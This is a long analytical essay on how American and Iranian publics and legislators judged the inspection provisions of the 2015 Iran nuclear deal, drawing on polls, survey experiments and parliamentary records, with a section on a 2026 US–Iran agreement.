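The two September rows from the Post and ABC are the most useful because the pollsters split one sample in half and changed only the description of the deal. Support exceeded opposition by ten points when the question mentioned inspectors and renewed sanctions, and by one point when it didn't.

The longer version mentioned both inspectors and the return of sanctions, and some people may have been won over only by the sanctions. Chance could also explain part of the difference. The July poll covered 1,002 adults, according to The Week's *A majority of Americans support the Iran nuclear deal*. If September's was about as large, each half had around 500 people, and chance alone can produce a six-point gap in support between groups of that size. In March, before the final deal, 59% supported a similar bargain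 in a question that, as quoted by The Washington Times (2015), did not mention inspectors.

The split sample provides no evidence about the disputed rules either, because neither version of the question mentioned undeclared sites. The specialists were arguing about those sites, and hardly anyone denied that inspectors would monitor the facilities Iran had declared.

When pollsters made it easy to admit ignorance, many people did. Nearly half chose "don't know enough to say" in the Jewish Journal's poll. In August, when Princeton Survey Research Associates asked what the agreement was meant to achieve, 51% said they were unsure, according to iMediaEthics (2015). Probably few of them could have described the rules for entering a suspected secret site.

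Some advocacy groups did ask about those rules, but they described them wrongly. In August, Secure America Now asked whether members of Congress should vote for a deal that gave Iran "24 days notice" before inspections of its nuclear labs. Respondents said no by 64% to 27%, though Democrats were almost evenly split. Under the actual deal, inspectors would have had access to Iran's declared labs within a day. In the same poll, 88% rejected a deal that would let Iran inspect its own nuclear sites without international supervision, which nobody had proposed. The Israel Project told people in September that Iranians would inspect Parchin themselves and send the results to the UN "instead of allowing inspectors to come see the facility". Given that description, 66% disapproved of the deal, compared with 49% on a plainer question. These results suggest how strongly the false descriptions could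 turn people who believed them against the deal, but they do not show how many people believed them.

### The Citizen Cabinet

Researchers at the University of Maryland studied what voters would recommend after having the deal explained and hearing the arguments on both sides. The Program for Public Consultation's *Assessing the Iran Deal* (2015) reports the results for 702 registered voters, whom the researchers called a "Citizen Cabinet" and surveyed on 17–20 August. The voters came from a panel that the polling firm Nielsen Scarborough had recruited by random sampling. Congressional staff and other experts had checked the explanation and arguments for accuracy and balance.

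The voters first read a briefing on the dispute and the main terms of the deal, and rated how acceptable they would find it if Congress approved the deal and if Congress rejected it. They then read seven criticisms of the deal, each with a rebuttal, and said how convincing they found each. Next, they weighed arguments for and against tougher sanctions, a new round of negotiations and military threats as alternatives to the deal. They then rated approval and rejection again, and finally recommended one or the other to their members of Congress.

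No criticism convinced more of the panel than the one about access, which was that the deal did not provide "anytime/anywhere access", that getting into a site could take up to 24 days, and that Iran could hide illegal activities in the meantime. It convinced 79% of the panel, including 89% of Republicans and 71% of Democrats. The rebuttal was that Iran would find it very hard to cheat without being caught, because the United States would watch a suspect site during any delay and nuclear work leaves traces. It convinced 53% of the panel, including the same share of Democrats, 71%, but only 34% of Republicans.

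Yet 52% of the panel recommended approving the deal in the first vote, while 47% recommended rejecting it. The researchers then asked the opponents which alternative they preferred and let them reconsider. After this, 3% of the panel switched to approval, raising support to 55%. The remaining opponents preferred tougher sanctions (23% of the panel), new negotiations (14%) or military threats (7%).

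Many people found the access criticism convincing and still supported the deal. Since 79% of the panel found the criticism convincing and 55% recommended approval, at least 34% must have done both, which is at least three in five of the deal's supporters. At least 32% of the panel, and at least 42% of the Democrats, must also have found both the criticism and the rebuttal convincing.

Majorities of the panel found each of the seven criticisms and each of the seven rebuttals convincing. The criticisms usually convinced more people, and their widest lead was 26 points, on access. But a voter who found a criticism convincing was only accepting that the deal had a flaw. To recommend rejecting the deal, the voter also had to think an alternative would turn out better.

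The proposal for new negotiations promised "true anytime/anywhere inspections", which critics said the deal lacked, and 59% of respondents found the case for it convincing. But 79% thought Iran was unlikely to resume negotiations and concede more, and Republicans were as doubtful as Democrats. 81% thought military threats would probably fail to make Iran give up enrichment and accept such inspections. Tougher sanctions looked more promising, since 59% expected most countries to go along with them, but the researchers did not ask whether the sanctions would make Iran give way.

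The arguments moved opinion only a little. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average rating for approval rose from 5.1 to 5.3, and the average rating for rejection fell from 5.6 to 5.1. Republicans moved in the same direction but stayed firmly against the deal.

The 55% should be read with some caution because only opponents got a second chance to choose, so support could rise but not fall. The first vote of 52% to 47% is the fairer measure, and with a margin of error of 3.7 points it is too close to call a clear majority. The survey also had no comparison group that skipped the briefing. In roughly the same week, Quinnipiac University found only 25% of voters for the deal and 55% against, according to the Jewish Journal. The briefing may account for much of that difference, but voters in the Maryland survey also had no easy way to say they were undecided, and their final question said the deal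 "requires [Iran] to accept intrusive inspections".

### What the panel read about inspections

The value of the exercise depends on whether the briefing was accurate. On access, it was better than much of what voters could have heard from politicians. It said that inspectors could enter any site where they had evidence of suspicious activity, including military bases, and that Iran could appeal to a council of the deal's members, which would decide by majority vote. But its claim that the process "cannot take more than 24 days" left out the question-and-answer stage before the count began, which had no deadline.

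The rebuttal in the questionnaire published by the Program for Public Consultation contained a stranger mistake. Its support for the claim that Iran could not remove every sign of nuclear activity was that Geiger counters could detect whether significant nuclear material had been in an area "in the previous several months".

A Geiger counter detects only the radiation reaching it at that moment, so it can help only if enough radioactive material remains, and it cannot measure how enriched that material is. The IAEA relied on swipe samples instead. Uranium decays so slowly that a particle big enough for the laboratory to analyse, even a highly enriched one, might average less than one decay a day. A Geiger counter could not distinguish that from natural background radiation, which it picks up many times a minute.

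So the rebuttal's conclusion about uranium was roughly correct, but its reasoning was wrong. It understated how long uranium particles can reveal a site, which is years rather than months. Its claim that signs of "nuclear activities" in general were impossible to remove was too broad, because specialists on both sides accepted that Iran might hide weapons experiments that didn't use uranium. The criticism was more careful. Its claim that inspectors could detect some illegal activities after a delay, but not others, was close to what the experts agreed on. The panel's preference for the criticism was therefore quite sound, although it probably owed more to the appeal of the argument than to any knowledge of sampling.

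It is unclear whether the mistake helped the rebuttal. A familiar Geiger counter may have been more persuasive than an account of cotton cloths and mass measurements, or it may have sounded flimsy. Either way, voters had little chance of spotting the error, which the staff and experts who checked the text had missed. The briefing gave voters more information than other polls did, but they still had to trust whoever wrote it.

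The Citizen Cabinet questionnaire also left out the secret arrangements, with no mention of Parchin or the documents that Congress could not read. The Associated Press published its first story about Iran's role in the sampling on 19 August, the third of the survey's four days. The survey is good evidence of how voters weighed a published rule after hearing it explained, but not of how they would have weighed terms kept secret from them.

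### A new deal, and the parties change places

In April 2025, after Washington and Tehran had reopened nuclear talks, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and Ipsos asked 1,019 American adults about a similar agreement, which would trade some sanctions relief for strict limits on Iran's programme. *Six in 10 Americans Support US Participation in a Nuclear Agreement* (El Baz and Smeltz, 2025) reports that 61% wanted the United States to take part, including 78% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans. Republican opposition was 57%, compared with 34% to 41% in the council's surveys between 2016 and 2023.

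Two weeks later, Republicans appeared much more supportive of an agreement. In the University of Maryland Critical Issues Poll's *Attitudes Toward Iran's Nuclear Program* (2025), 69% of 1,008 adults, and 64% of Republicans, preferred a negotiated agreement "with stringent monitoring". Only 14% preferred military action. This question also left out sanctions relief and offered military action as the only other policy. As with the Post's split sample, too much changed at once to isolate the effect of monitoring.

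In February 2026 the United States went to war with Iran, and on 15 June the two governments announced a preliminary agreement to end the fighting and negotiate over the nuclear programme. A few days later, YouGov (2026) found that 32% of Americans supported the agreement, 24% opposed it and 44% were unsure. Republicans were now more supportive than Democrats, reversing the pattern of 2015. Donald Trump's agreement had the support of 53% of Republicans and 21% of Democrats, whereas Pew had found in July 2015 that 13% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats supported Obama's.

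The terms alone are very unlikely to explain why each party preferred its own president's agreement, although the two deals were very different and a voter could consistently want an end to a war and oppose the 2015 deal. Many people were probably relying on elite cues, which are signals from politicians, parties or experts that people use in place of their own assessment. Daron Shaw, a Republican pollster who helps run the Fox News poll, said that voters' views on foreign policy "are shaped by what their partisan elites tell them". In August 2015, 76% of voters polled by Fox said Senator Chuck Schumer's opposition to the deal made no difference to them, but people are poor judges of what has influenced them, and a party's general line matters more than any one senator.

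Wording mattered again. When the polling firm Quantus Insights described the June agreement as stopping hostilities, reopening shipping through the Strait of Hormuz and starting talks, it found 56% approval overall and 48% among Democrats. FiftyPlusOne's *What we know so far about American’s opinions on the Iran Deal* (2026) suggests that this description may have raised approval because it left out contentious items such as a reconstruction fund for Iran.

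Doubts about whether any agreement would work had barely changed since 2015. Just before the June announcement, 64% of voters told Fox that a deal was unlikely to stop Iran from pursuing nuclear weapons, compared with 63% in 2015. More Democrats (73%) than Republicans (53%) now said so. Ipsos' *Americans split on what they think the U.S. should do next* (2026) found 65% not confident that an agreement would prevent an Iranian bomb, compared with 64% on a similar Post and ABC question in July 2015.

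Americans reacted strongly to one technical matter, Iran's stock of enriched uranium. In another YouGov poll (2026), conducted at the end of May, 68% wanted a deal to end the war as quickly as possible, but only 34% did if Iran could keep the uranium. Pollsters reporting on the June agreement said much less about inspectors, although the two governments already disagreed about them. On 24 June the head of the IAEA said his inspectors would visit Iran's enrichment sites, and Tehran replied that they could come only after a final deal, according to AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026).

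## Do stricter inspections persuade people who distrust the other side?

In the polls of 2015, people who liked the deal tended to have confidence in the monitoring, but the polls couldn't show which opinion came first. Experiments can get closer to an answer, because researchers control what people read and can see whether their opinions change. In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) used two survey experiments on the American public, with the Iran deal as their case, to test whether people's existing beliefs affect how they interpret an adversary's attempts to reassure them.

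### Costly signals and motivated scepticism

Promises alone may not reassure an adversary, because a government that planned to cheat would make the same ones. International relations theorists usually answer that an honest government should send a "costly signal" by doing something a cheat would lose too much by copying. For example, if a government opened its military bases to foreign inspectors, an honest state might give up some secrets, but a cheating state could lose its weapons programme.

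Suppose one American thinks there is a 70% chance that Iran will keep its word, and another thinks the chance is 30%. Both believe that an honest Iran would accept strict inspections 80% of the time and a cheating Iran only 20% of the time. If Iran accepts, the standard rule for revising probabilities raises the second person's estimate to (0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2), or 63%, and the first person's to 90%. The sceptic's estimate moves further, and the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 27.

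Standard models treat a signal's cost as the same whoever receives it. Kertzer and colleagues argued that the recipient's beliefs matter too, drawing on research into motivated scepticism, the tendency to accept information that fits one's beliefs and dismiss information that doesn't. If the second American decides that a cheating Iran would accept inspectors just as readily, perhaps because it expects to fool them, she learns nothing from the offer and stays at 30%. The first still rises to 90%, so the gap grows to 60 points.

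### Whose beliefs changed

The results were consistent with motivated scepticism. Kertzer and colleagues found that the people most likely to change their beliefs were "those who need reassurance the least", so costly signals drove opinions further apart. They concluded that a government trying to reassure others needs to know something about its audience's outlook beforehand.

If inspections work like other costly signals, an Iranian promise to open military sites like Parchin would have reassured mainly Americans who were already inclined to believe Iran. The promise was also unclear, since American officials said Iran would open its military sites and Iranian ministers said it would not.

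Access to military sites could still matter a great deal for catching a weapons programme. Specialists worried about what Iran might do at those sites, which can't be judged from how the public feels about Iran.

People who still distrust Iran after it accepts stricter inspections may be biased, but they may also have good reasons. Someone who first saw a 5% chance that Iran was honest would raise it to only 17% in the calculation above, even if she interpreted Iran's acceptance exactly as everyone else did. It was also reasonable to think that Iran might accept inspectors even if it was cheating, since David Albright and Olli Heinonen, both experienced in nuclear inspections, thought it could hide small sites from them.

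People could also support a deal without trusting Iran. Obama made this argument to Americans, and many of the agreement's supporters in Pew's July poll seem to have distrusted Iran. Someone whom no Iranian concession could reassure might still have preferred an agreement with inspectors to one without them.

Both experiments studied members of the American public, so they are weaker evidence about legislators and specialists, who knew more about the inspections. Weak terms may also damage a deal when opponents attack them, even if stricter terms would reassure few distrustful people. The complaint about the 24 days convinced 89% of the Republicans in the Citizen Cabinet, the voters whom the University of Maryland briefed on the deal.

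### Experts with a party label

If the terms don't persuade distrustful people, someone they trust might. Guisinger and Saunders, in *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues*, tested this on nine foreign policy questions in a 2012 survey of 2,000 Americans. For each question, a control group read only some background, while three other groups also read an expert opinion. All three read the same opinion, but the researchers attributed it to experts in general for one group, to Democratic experts for another and to Republican experts for the third.

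One question asked whether the United States should bomb Iran's nuclear programme, which the quoted experts opposed. Another asked whether it should make more use of the World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes, which the experts favoured. Republicans reacted to the two questions in very different ways:

| What Republicans read | Support for bombing Iran's programme | Support for using the WTO system more |
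|---|---|---|
| Background only | 58% | 13% |
| Opinion of experts in general | 7 points lower (could be chance) | 23 points higher |
| Opinion of Democratic experts | 2 points lower (could be chance) | 23 points higher |
| Opinion of Republican experts | 14 points lower | 34 points higher |

On trade disputes, experts from both parties changed Republicans' views. On Iran, only Republican experts clearly did, and they mostly made Republicans more uncertain. Of the 14-point shift, about 8 points went to "don't know" and 6 to opposing the airstrike. The evidence for the Iran result is weaker than it appears in the table, because in the study's main statistical model it meets only the looser of the usual standards for statistical significance. Democrats did not change their minds about Iran whichever experts they read, but 60% of them already opposed an airstrike.

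Guisinger and Saunders attribute the difference to what people already thought. Few had an opinion about trade disputes, and the parties were not far apart, so people could take in the information regardless of who supplied it. On Iran, the parties were already divided: 60% of Democrats opposed an airstrike, compared with 22% of Republicans. People therefore listened mainly to their own side. On another divisive issue, a market in greenhouse gas emission permits, an endorsement by Republican experts raised Republican support by 11 points and lowered Democratic support by the same amount, although Democrats had previously favoured the policy.

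Nuclear inspections resemble both kinds of issue. Most people knew as little about swipe samples as about trade disputes, so they might have been open to advice from any competent specialist. But they heard about inspections as part of an agreement that already divided the parties. If Guisinger and Saunders are right, the public statement by more than 70 nonproliferation specialists was unlikely to win over many Republican voters, and a few well-known Republican experts might have persuaded more of them.

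Arms control does not have to divide the parties like this. Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf found that between 84% and 88% of Americans, across party lines, supported talks with Russia and China, although they knew little about specific agreements.

Even an effective message may stop working once an issue is in the news. In 2012, a message citing experts in general raised Democrats' support for intervening in Syria by 9 points. Guisinger and Saunders repeated the question in August and September 2013, when the United States seemed close to launching airstrikes, and the expert messages had almost no effect. People may have been too tired of war to reconsider. The Iran deal was also constantly in the news in the summer of 2015, so effects measured in the quieter autumn of 2012 may not predict how well expert messages worked for the deal.

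### Arguments on both sides

In a January 2022 survey experiment, YouGov asked 1,000 Americans what they thought of the Iran deal, showed them one argument for it and one against, and asked again. The arguments came without names or party labels. Depending on their group, respondents read about the deal's general merits, American alliances, security, or trust and verification. The trust and verification group read the favourable argument that the deal did not rest on trust, that it gave inspectors unprecedented access, and that they had found Iran complying when the United States withdrew.

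Support fell in all four groups, by 7 points on average, while opposition rose by 3 points and "don't know" by 4. Most supporters who changed their minds became unsure rather than opposed. In the verification group, 29% of the original supporters changed their minds, but so did 16% of the original opponents, with 10% moving to support and 6% to "don't know." In the other groups, opponents who changed their minds mostly became unsure.

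This is at most weak evidence that inspections are the best argument to use on opponents, because the numbers are very small. Each group had about 250 people, and fewer than half of those in the verification group opposed the deal at the start, so one in ten of those opponents is about a dozen people at most. Overall, the differences among the four kinds of argument were no larger than chance could explain.

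The same people also read arguments about the plan by Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. Only the arguments about alliances had a measurable effect, and they mainly left more people unsure. Opinions should have been easy to change, because the subject was much less familiar and did not strongly divide the parties. The likely reason they were not is that these respondents read both sides, whereas Guisinger and Saunders gave theirs a single expert view. People who know little about a subject may accept an expert's advice if it is the only opinion they hear, but give up on deciding when they hear two. In 2015 the public heard at least two expert opinions about small secret sites.

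Advocacy groups had less reason to present both sides. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that opposed the deal, surveyed 865 voters online on 13 July, the day before negotiators concluded the agreement, to find out which criticisms would alarm people most. *Iran Nuclear Deal Messaging* (Schreiber and Fender, 2015) reports that each message left 80% to 84% of voters at least somewhat concerned, and 43% to 57% extremely concerned. Schreiber, Heritage's director of strategic marketing, and Fender advised linking the deal to existing fears, above all that Iran would spend its sanctions relief on terrorism.

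One message to voters was that "the only thing this treaty dismantles is the sanctions and inspections". The claim about inspections was false, since the deal would greatly expand them. But 85% of voters who were familiar with the agreement found the message concerning, compared with 79% of the others, and Schreiber and Fender recommended it for better-informed audiences. The final text was not yet public, so the familiar voters must have learned about the agreement from the April framework or the news. What they learned evidently did not stop most of them from finding a false claim about inspections concerning. The difference between the groups is small, though, and Heritage did not say how many people were in each.

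The survey is poor evidence of how opinion formed. It measured concern rather than opposition, and even committed supporters of the deal could be concerned that Iran might fund terrorists. Its report also includes no answers from voters who saw a rebuttal or no message at all. The survey is better evidence of what advocates found useful to say. Their strongest messages were about terrorism and a nuclear arms race in the Middle East, which voters could worry about without knowing any inspection rules.

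### Why a hawk's endorsement counts for more

Legislators who can't assess an agreement may also look for someone to follow, and Kreps, Saunders and Schultz explain in *The Ratification Premium* why they should prefer to follow a hawk. Their mathematical model has a president, a legislator whose vote decides the outcome, and a specialist in the legislature who can endorse the treaty. The president and the specialist know whether the adversary will comply, but the deciding legislator does not. In practice, whether the adversary will comply depends partly on how good the inspections are.

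Everyone in the model cares about two things, resources for use at home and influence abroad. If the country devotes a share *m* of its resources to the military and the adversary devotes a share *f*, a politician's satisfaction is:

(1 − *m*) + *g* × *m* ÷ (*m* + *f*)

The first part is what remains for other purposes, and the second is the country's share of influence, which depends on its military effort compared with the adversary's. The number *g* measures how much the politician cares about influence, so hawks have a higher *g* than doves. Suppose that each country spends 20% of its resources on its military and a treaty would cut both to 10%. A hawk with a *g* of 0.8 and a dove with a *g* of 0.45 would then score the possible outcomes as follows:

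| Outcome | Hawk | Dove |
|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 1.20 | 1.03 |
| Treaty, and the adversary complies | 1.30 | 1.13 |
| Treaty, and the adversary cheats | 1.17 | 1.05 |

The hawk wants the treaty only if the adversary will comply, but the dove wants it either way because she would like to spend less on weapons. The hawk's support is therefore strong evidence to an uninformed colleague that the adversary won't cheat, while the dove's support is almost no evidence. The dove may be honest when she says the inspections are good, but her colleague has no way to know.

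A dovish president can win a hawkish specialist's endorsement by offering something in return, usually more military spending in areas the treaty doesn't cover. Kreps and colleagues call this added concession the "ratification premium". The endorsement can still be convincing when everyone knows about the bargain, if the specialist is hawkish enough. Jimmy Carter came close to such a bargain over SALT II, and Barack Obama won approval of the 2010 New START treaty with Russia by agreeing to a major modernisation of American nuclear weapons. Richard Nixon and George W. Bush, by contrast, had no trouble getting their arms treaties approved.

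These are only a few cases, and the theory leaves voters out. Just before the Senate voted on New START, 83% of Americans told Pew that they had heard little or nothing about it. The theory also allows for politicians who oppose a treaty only to deny the president a victory, and they may be impossible to distinguish from sincere hawks.

Much of the same reasoning applies to the Iran deal, although the United States gave up sanctions rather than weapons. A president who badly wanted to avoid a war might have signed even if he thought Iran would probably cheat, so a doubtful senator had reason to discount his praise of the inspections. Praise from an informed hawk would have been more persuasive. But Obama had less reason to make concessions to win it than he had in 2010, because he now needed only enough Democrats to sustain his veto, not two thirds of the Senate.

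Stricter inspections might therefore persuade distrustful people indirectly. A rule about military sites could satisfy a hawkish specialist who understands what it would catch, and her endorsement could then influence colleagues and voters who would never read the rule. Something like this may have helped the INF Treaty in 1988, when senators delayed their debate until Soviet negotiators had settled the disputes over inspections. We can't tell from the 2015 vote whether this would have worked for the Iran deal, because no Republican in Congress voted for it.

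## How was the same inspection system argued over in Iran?

Many Iranians worried that inspectors would see too much, especially at military bases, while American critics of the deal worried that they would see too little. On 9 April 2015, a week after the Lausanne framework, Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei, who had final authority over nuclear policy, said that "Iran's military sites cannot be inspected under the excuse of nuclear supervision". The Iran Primer's *Key Issues in Dispute on Nuke Deal* also quotes his defence minister, who called such visits a red line the same day.

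The Revolutionary Guard, the elite military force that answers to Khamenei, used stronger language. Its deputy leader, Hossein Salami, told state television that Iran would not become "a paradise for spies" and would answer anyone who spoke of inspecting military sites with "hot lead", according to Military Times' *Iran's powerful Guard rejects inspection of military sites* (2015). The Guard's aerospace commander promised "hot bullets" in Tasnim's *No Inspection Whatsoever of Iran's Military Sites Allowed*. On 20 May Khamenei also ruled out interviews with nuclear scientists, according to a Belfer Center news brief.

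Section Q of the final text applied to any undeclared location where the IAEA had a nuclear concern, including military sites, and five members of the Joint Commission could overrule Iran's objections. The nearest thing to an exemption was a promise that requests would not be aimed at interfering with Iranian military activities. This restricted the inspectors' reasons for a visit but did not put any place off limits.

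### One agreement, two descriptions

The two governments had described the inspections differently since April. The White House fact sheet on the framework promised access to suspicious sites "anywhere in the country", without mentioning military bases. Foreign Minister Javad Zarif responded on Iranian television that "the Americans put what they wanted in the fact sheet" (RFE/RL, 2015). The governments also disagreed about sanctions. President Hassan Rouhani told Iranians that financial and UN sanctions would end on the first day of the deal, while Barack Obama spoke of relief in phases. The Belfer Center's *Decoding the Iran Nuclear Deal* attributed the differences partly to political spin and partly to points the negotiators had yet to settle.

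Some Iranian legislators suspected that their negotiators had already given way. After a closed session on 24 May, one legislator said Deputy Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi had told members that Iran accepted "managed" inspections of military sites, according to Al-Monitor's *Has Iran already accepted inspections at military sites?* (2015). Araghchi told the state news agency IRNA the same day that Iran would not allow access to its military sites, but he also said he had explained the procedures for "managed access" to non-nuclear sites. The two accounts are compatible if Araghchi did not count a managed visit as an inspection.

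In June Amano said publicly that Iran had already agreed to give access to sites, documents and people, another Belfer Center brief reports. But on 23 June, 214 of the 244 members present in Iran's parliament voted for a law forbidding inspections of military sites, according to *Iranian lawmakers pass law banning inspections of military sites*.

The Los Angeles Times' *Iran can deny access to military sites, foreign minister says* (2015) reports that, once the deal was public, Zarif told parliament his team had "fully achieved" the red line on military sites. Khamenei's adviser Ali Akbar Velayati more candidly acknowledged that the other powers might read the text differently, saying that Iran would forbid access "irrespective of the different interpretations", according to the blog Uskowi on Iran (2015). Secretary of State John Kerry played down the conflict that week, saying that "often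 comments are made publicly, and things can evolve that are different".

In April, David Albright, the former weapons inspector, had suggested in Gordon's *Outline Of Iran Nuclear Deal Sounds Different From Each Side* that Zarif and Rouhani might want to "break the news back home slowly" because they had conceded so much. He also warned that Iran might come to think it had made room to backtrack.

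American opponents quoted the Iranian statements. Ed Royce opened the House Foreign Affairs hearing of 22 April with Khamenei's refusal and a remark by Salami that inspectors would not see even an ordinary base "in their dreams". Eliot Engel, a Democrat, had a similar worry about Iranian leaders' repeated insistence that sanctions would end as soon as the deal was signed. He said that even if this was only spin, repeating it would make it harder for them to back down. Representative John Sarbanes, another Democrat, was "deeply troubled" by the June law, according to The Tower (2015).

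Iranian critics followed American officials just as closely. The parliamentary commission that reviewed the deal tracked their statements throughout and complained that Obama and others boasted that the agreement limited and condemned Iran. When either government reassured its critics at home, it gave critics in the other country more to object to.

### The commission's review

Alireza Zakani, a hardliner, chaired the 15-member commission. The Critical Threats Project's *The Iranian Parliament's Response to President Rouhani* (2015) contains the commission's report in English, with commentary by Frederick Kagan of the American Enterprise Institute. The members said they worked for 170 hours, including 56 hours with negotiators, nuclear officials and other experts and 23 hours visiting Natanz, Fordow and the Arak reactor.

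The commission still had trouble getting information. It sent 40 questions about unclear passages to the Foreign Ministry and 20 to Iran's atomic energy organisation. The atomic energy organisation replied, but the ministry had not replied by the time the commission wrote its report. Where the text was unclear, the commission decided to rely on Iranian officials' statements. As Kagan noticed, Iranian legislators, like American ones, therefore had to take their own negotiators' word on many points.

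But the members did not accept what Zarif said about military sites. They concluded that the JCPOA made access to such sites "possible" within 24 days of a request, and that the inspections went far beyond the Additional Protocol. The Obama administration was telling Congress something similar, but the commission treated it as a serious flaw and recommended an absolute ban on visits to military sites.

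The commission also objected to the purchasing rules, which few Americans discussed. Iran would have to let foreign suppliers check how it used certain "dual-use" goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. The commission feared that these checks would let spies into factories that had no nuclear role.

Another complaint was that the IAEA would check whether Iran had kept its promises, but no independent body would check whether the United States and Europe had lifted sanctions. This was only partly fair. Iran could read for itself whether a sanctions law was still in force, and it could complain at the Joint Commission, where it had a seat. But it would have been much harder for Iran to prove that American pressure was quietly keeping foreign banks away.

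Five of the 15 members protested that the report ignored "very positive points" in the deal, according to The Iran Primer. One of them was Masoud Pezeshkian, who became Iran's president in 2024.

### Amano in Tehran, and the fear of spying

Amano met the commission on 20 September, the day he visited Parchin. Radio Zamaneh's *Amano takes questions on nuclear pact in private* reports that he agreed to come only if the session was closed to the media. Zakani told him that the IAEA had failed in its duties and denied Iran even the minimum services it owed a member, according to Tasnim's *Iranian Parliamentary Commission Criticizes IAEA for Failing in Duties* (2015). Al-Monitor's *IAEA chief testifies before Iran parliament committee* (2015) reports that Amano was conciliatory, saying that the investigation of Iran's past work was not an "endless process".

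The commission asked Amano to protect classified nuclear information. The commission said he promised that the agency would not publish confidential technical material or "human information", which presumably meant details about scientists.

The legislators had reason to worry about this. Between 2010 and 2012 assassins killed several Iranian nuclear scientists, and Iran named the plants at Natanz and Fordow after two of them. A computer worm, Stuxnet, had also wrecked centrifuges at Natanz. According to Kagan's summary, Iranian officials claimed that the IAEA was a front for espionage and passed Iran's secrets to the United States and other countries.

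The commission's report cites no particular leak. The killings show that someone had identified the scientists, but not that inspectors supplied the names, since foreign intelligence services had their own sources. Still, the suspicion was not absurd, because American intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq in the 1990s to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military.

Iranian officials made the charge again after Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The locations of Natanz and Fordow had been public for years, so the attackers did not need the IAEA to find them. Inspectors know other useful details, such as how a hall is laid out and which machines are running. An outsider cannot easily tell whether an attacker got such details from inspectors, spies or satellites.

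Amano's promise was some reassurance, and his conduct in Washington supported it. In August he had annoyed US senators by keeping the secrecy that the Iranian commission demanded, and he could not have satisfied both. But an individual could still leak information that the agency had officially promised not to publish. Iranians could not check whether the agency kept its information secret, just as Americans could not check its sampling at Parchin.

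### From a ban to a condition

Zakani's commission had hoped to attach changes to the agreement itself. Kagan recounts that the speaker, Ali Larijani, sent the bill to a different commission, chaired by one of Zakani's five dissenters, and then kept most proposed amendments from a vote.

In a fierce debate, one member of parliament told the head of the atomic energy organisation that he would like to throw him into the core of the Arak reactor and surround him with cement, according to The Iran Primer (2015). On 11 October parliament approved the bill's general outline by 139 votes to 100, with 12 abstentions. The margin was wider in the final vote two days later, but 57 members were absent or did not vote.

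According to the Belfer Center's *Translation of Iranian legislation approving nuclear deal*, the law's sixth article forbade interviews and inspections of military sites "under the pretext of the JCPOA," except "on a case-by-case basis" with the approval of the Supreme National Security Council. The law also required the government to protect military secrets, and made its cooperation with the IAEA depend on the agency's precautions for keeping them.

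The new law also repealed the June ban. Hardliners could point to the word "never", but Iran now had a legal way to admit inspectors to a base, through a council that Rouhani headed, as Space War's *Iran nuclear review panel says deal flawed* notes. If the council refused a visit that the Joint Commission had called for, Iran would be in breach of the JCPOA, even if the refusal was legal under Iranian law.

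### What Iranians believed

In *Iranian Public Opinion on the Nuclear Agreement*, Mohseni, Gallagher and Ramsay (2015) report a University of Maryland survey of 1,000 Iranians, whom interviewers in Toronto telephoned on 8–18 August. Of these, 76% approved of the deal and 20% disapproved. Most were wrong about military sites, and those who were wrong liked the deal much more:

| What people thought the deal allowed at military sites | Share of respondents | Share of them who approved of the deal |
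|---|---|---|
| No IAEA inspections under any conditions | 61% | 92% |
| Inspections under certain conditions (correct) | 25% | 51% |
| Inspections whenever the IAEA thinks it necessary | 7% | 39% |

On these figures, about 56% of respondents both approved of the deal and thought it kept inspectors out of military sites. They made up nearly three quarters of the deal's supporters.

Support for the deal might not have collapsed if everyone had known its terms. Among people who wanted Rouhani's supporters to win the next election, 68% thought military sites were closed to inspectors, compared with 42% of those who preferred his critics. Many may have believed Rouhani's ministers because they already trusted him, or assumed that a deal they liked did not allow inspections there. Some respondents may also have thought it safer to repeat Khamenei's position to a stranger on the telephone.

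The mistaken belief about military sites lasted longer than a similar one about sanctions. Maryland's Center for International and Security Studies (CISSM) surveyed another 1,012 people between 29 December 2015 and 15 January 2016 for *Iranian Attitudes in Advance of the Parliamentary Elections* (2016). The share who thought the United States would lift all its sanctions had dropped from 59% to 40%, according to the blog Pax on Both Houses (2016). But 64% now thought the IAEA could not enter military sites, slightly more than in August, even though Amano had entered one in September.

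Support for the deal later fell, though not steadily. NIAC, an Iranian-American group, reported that strong approval dropped from 43% to 30% between August and January. Al-Monitor's *Iranians support restarting nuclear program if US backs out of deal* put overall approval at 63% in 2016, 55% just after Donald Trump's election and 67% in 2017. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs (2021) reports that approval was below half in 2019 and 2020, after Trump had left the agreement, and back at 51% in early 2021.

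Later in 2021, only 48% approved of the deal and 47% disapproved. The Iran Primer's *Poll* attributes the long decline to economic benefits that never arrived. This is plausible, since the share of Iranians who called the economy good fell from 54% in May 2015 to 25% in September 2021, according to CISSM's *Iranian Public Opinion at the Start of the Raisi Administration* (2021). These figures give no evidence that Iranians turned against the deal because they had learned more about inspections.

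### Did the ambiguity help?

The special commission told members of Iran's parliament on 4 October that inspectors could enter military sites, and they passed the bill nine days later, so the ambiguity did not win their votes by misleading them. Larijani's management and Khamenei's consent probably mattered more. But the ambiguity let members vote yes without openly crossing Khamenei's red line, and it let Rouhani avoid an argument with the public that he might have lost.

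In Washington, vague promises of "anytime, anywhere" access may have made it easier to win support for the framework in April. Iranian denials then helped opponents argue that the inspections were worthless. There is little sign that either the promises or the denials changed many votes in Congress.

Officials in both Tehran and Washington could truthfully have said that inspectors could enter a military site if they had a nuclear reason, under limits that protected the site's secrets. Araghchi seems to have told legislators something like this in private.

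In 2017, after Trump took office, Velayati called the IAEA's right to visit military sites an "invention" of Amano's, and a reformist legislator took a similar position, according to the Middle East Institute. Hardliners were no longer the only ones denying that the right existed. In January 2018 the deputy head of Iran's atomic energy organisation said that neither the JCPOA nor the Additional Protocol provided for such access, as Majidyar (2018) reports in *Iran rejects US demand for inspection of military sites*.

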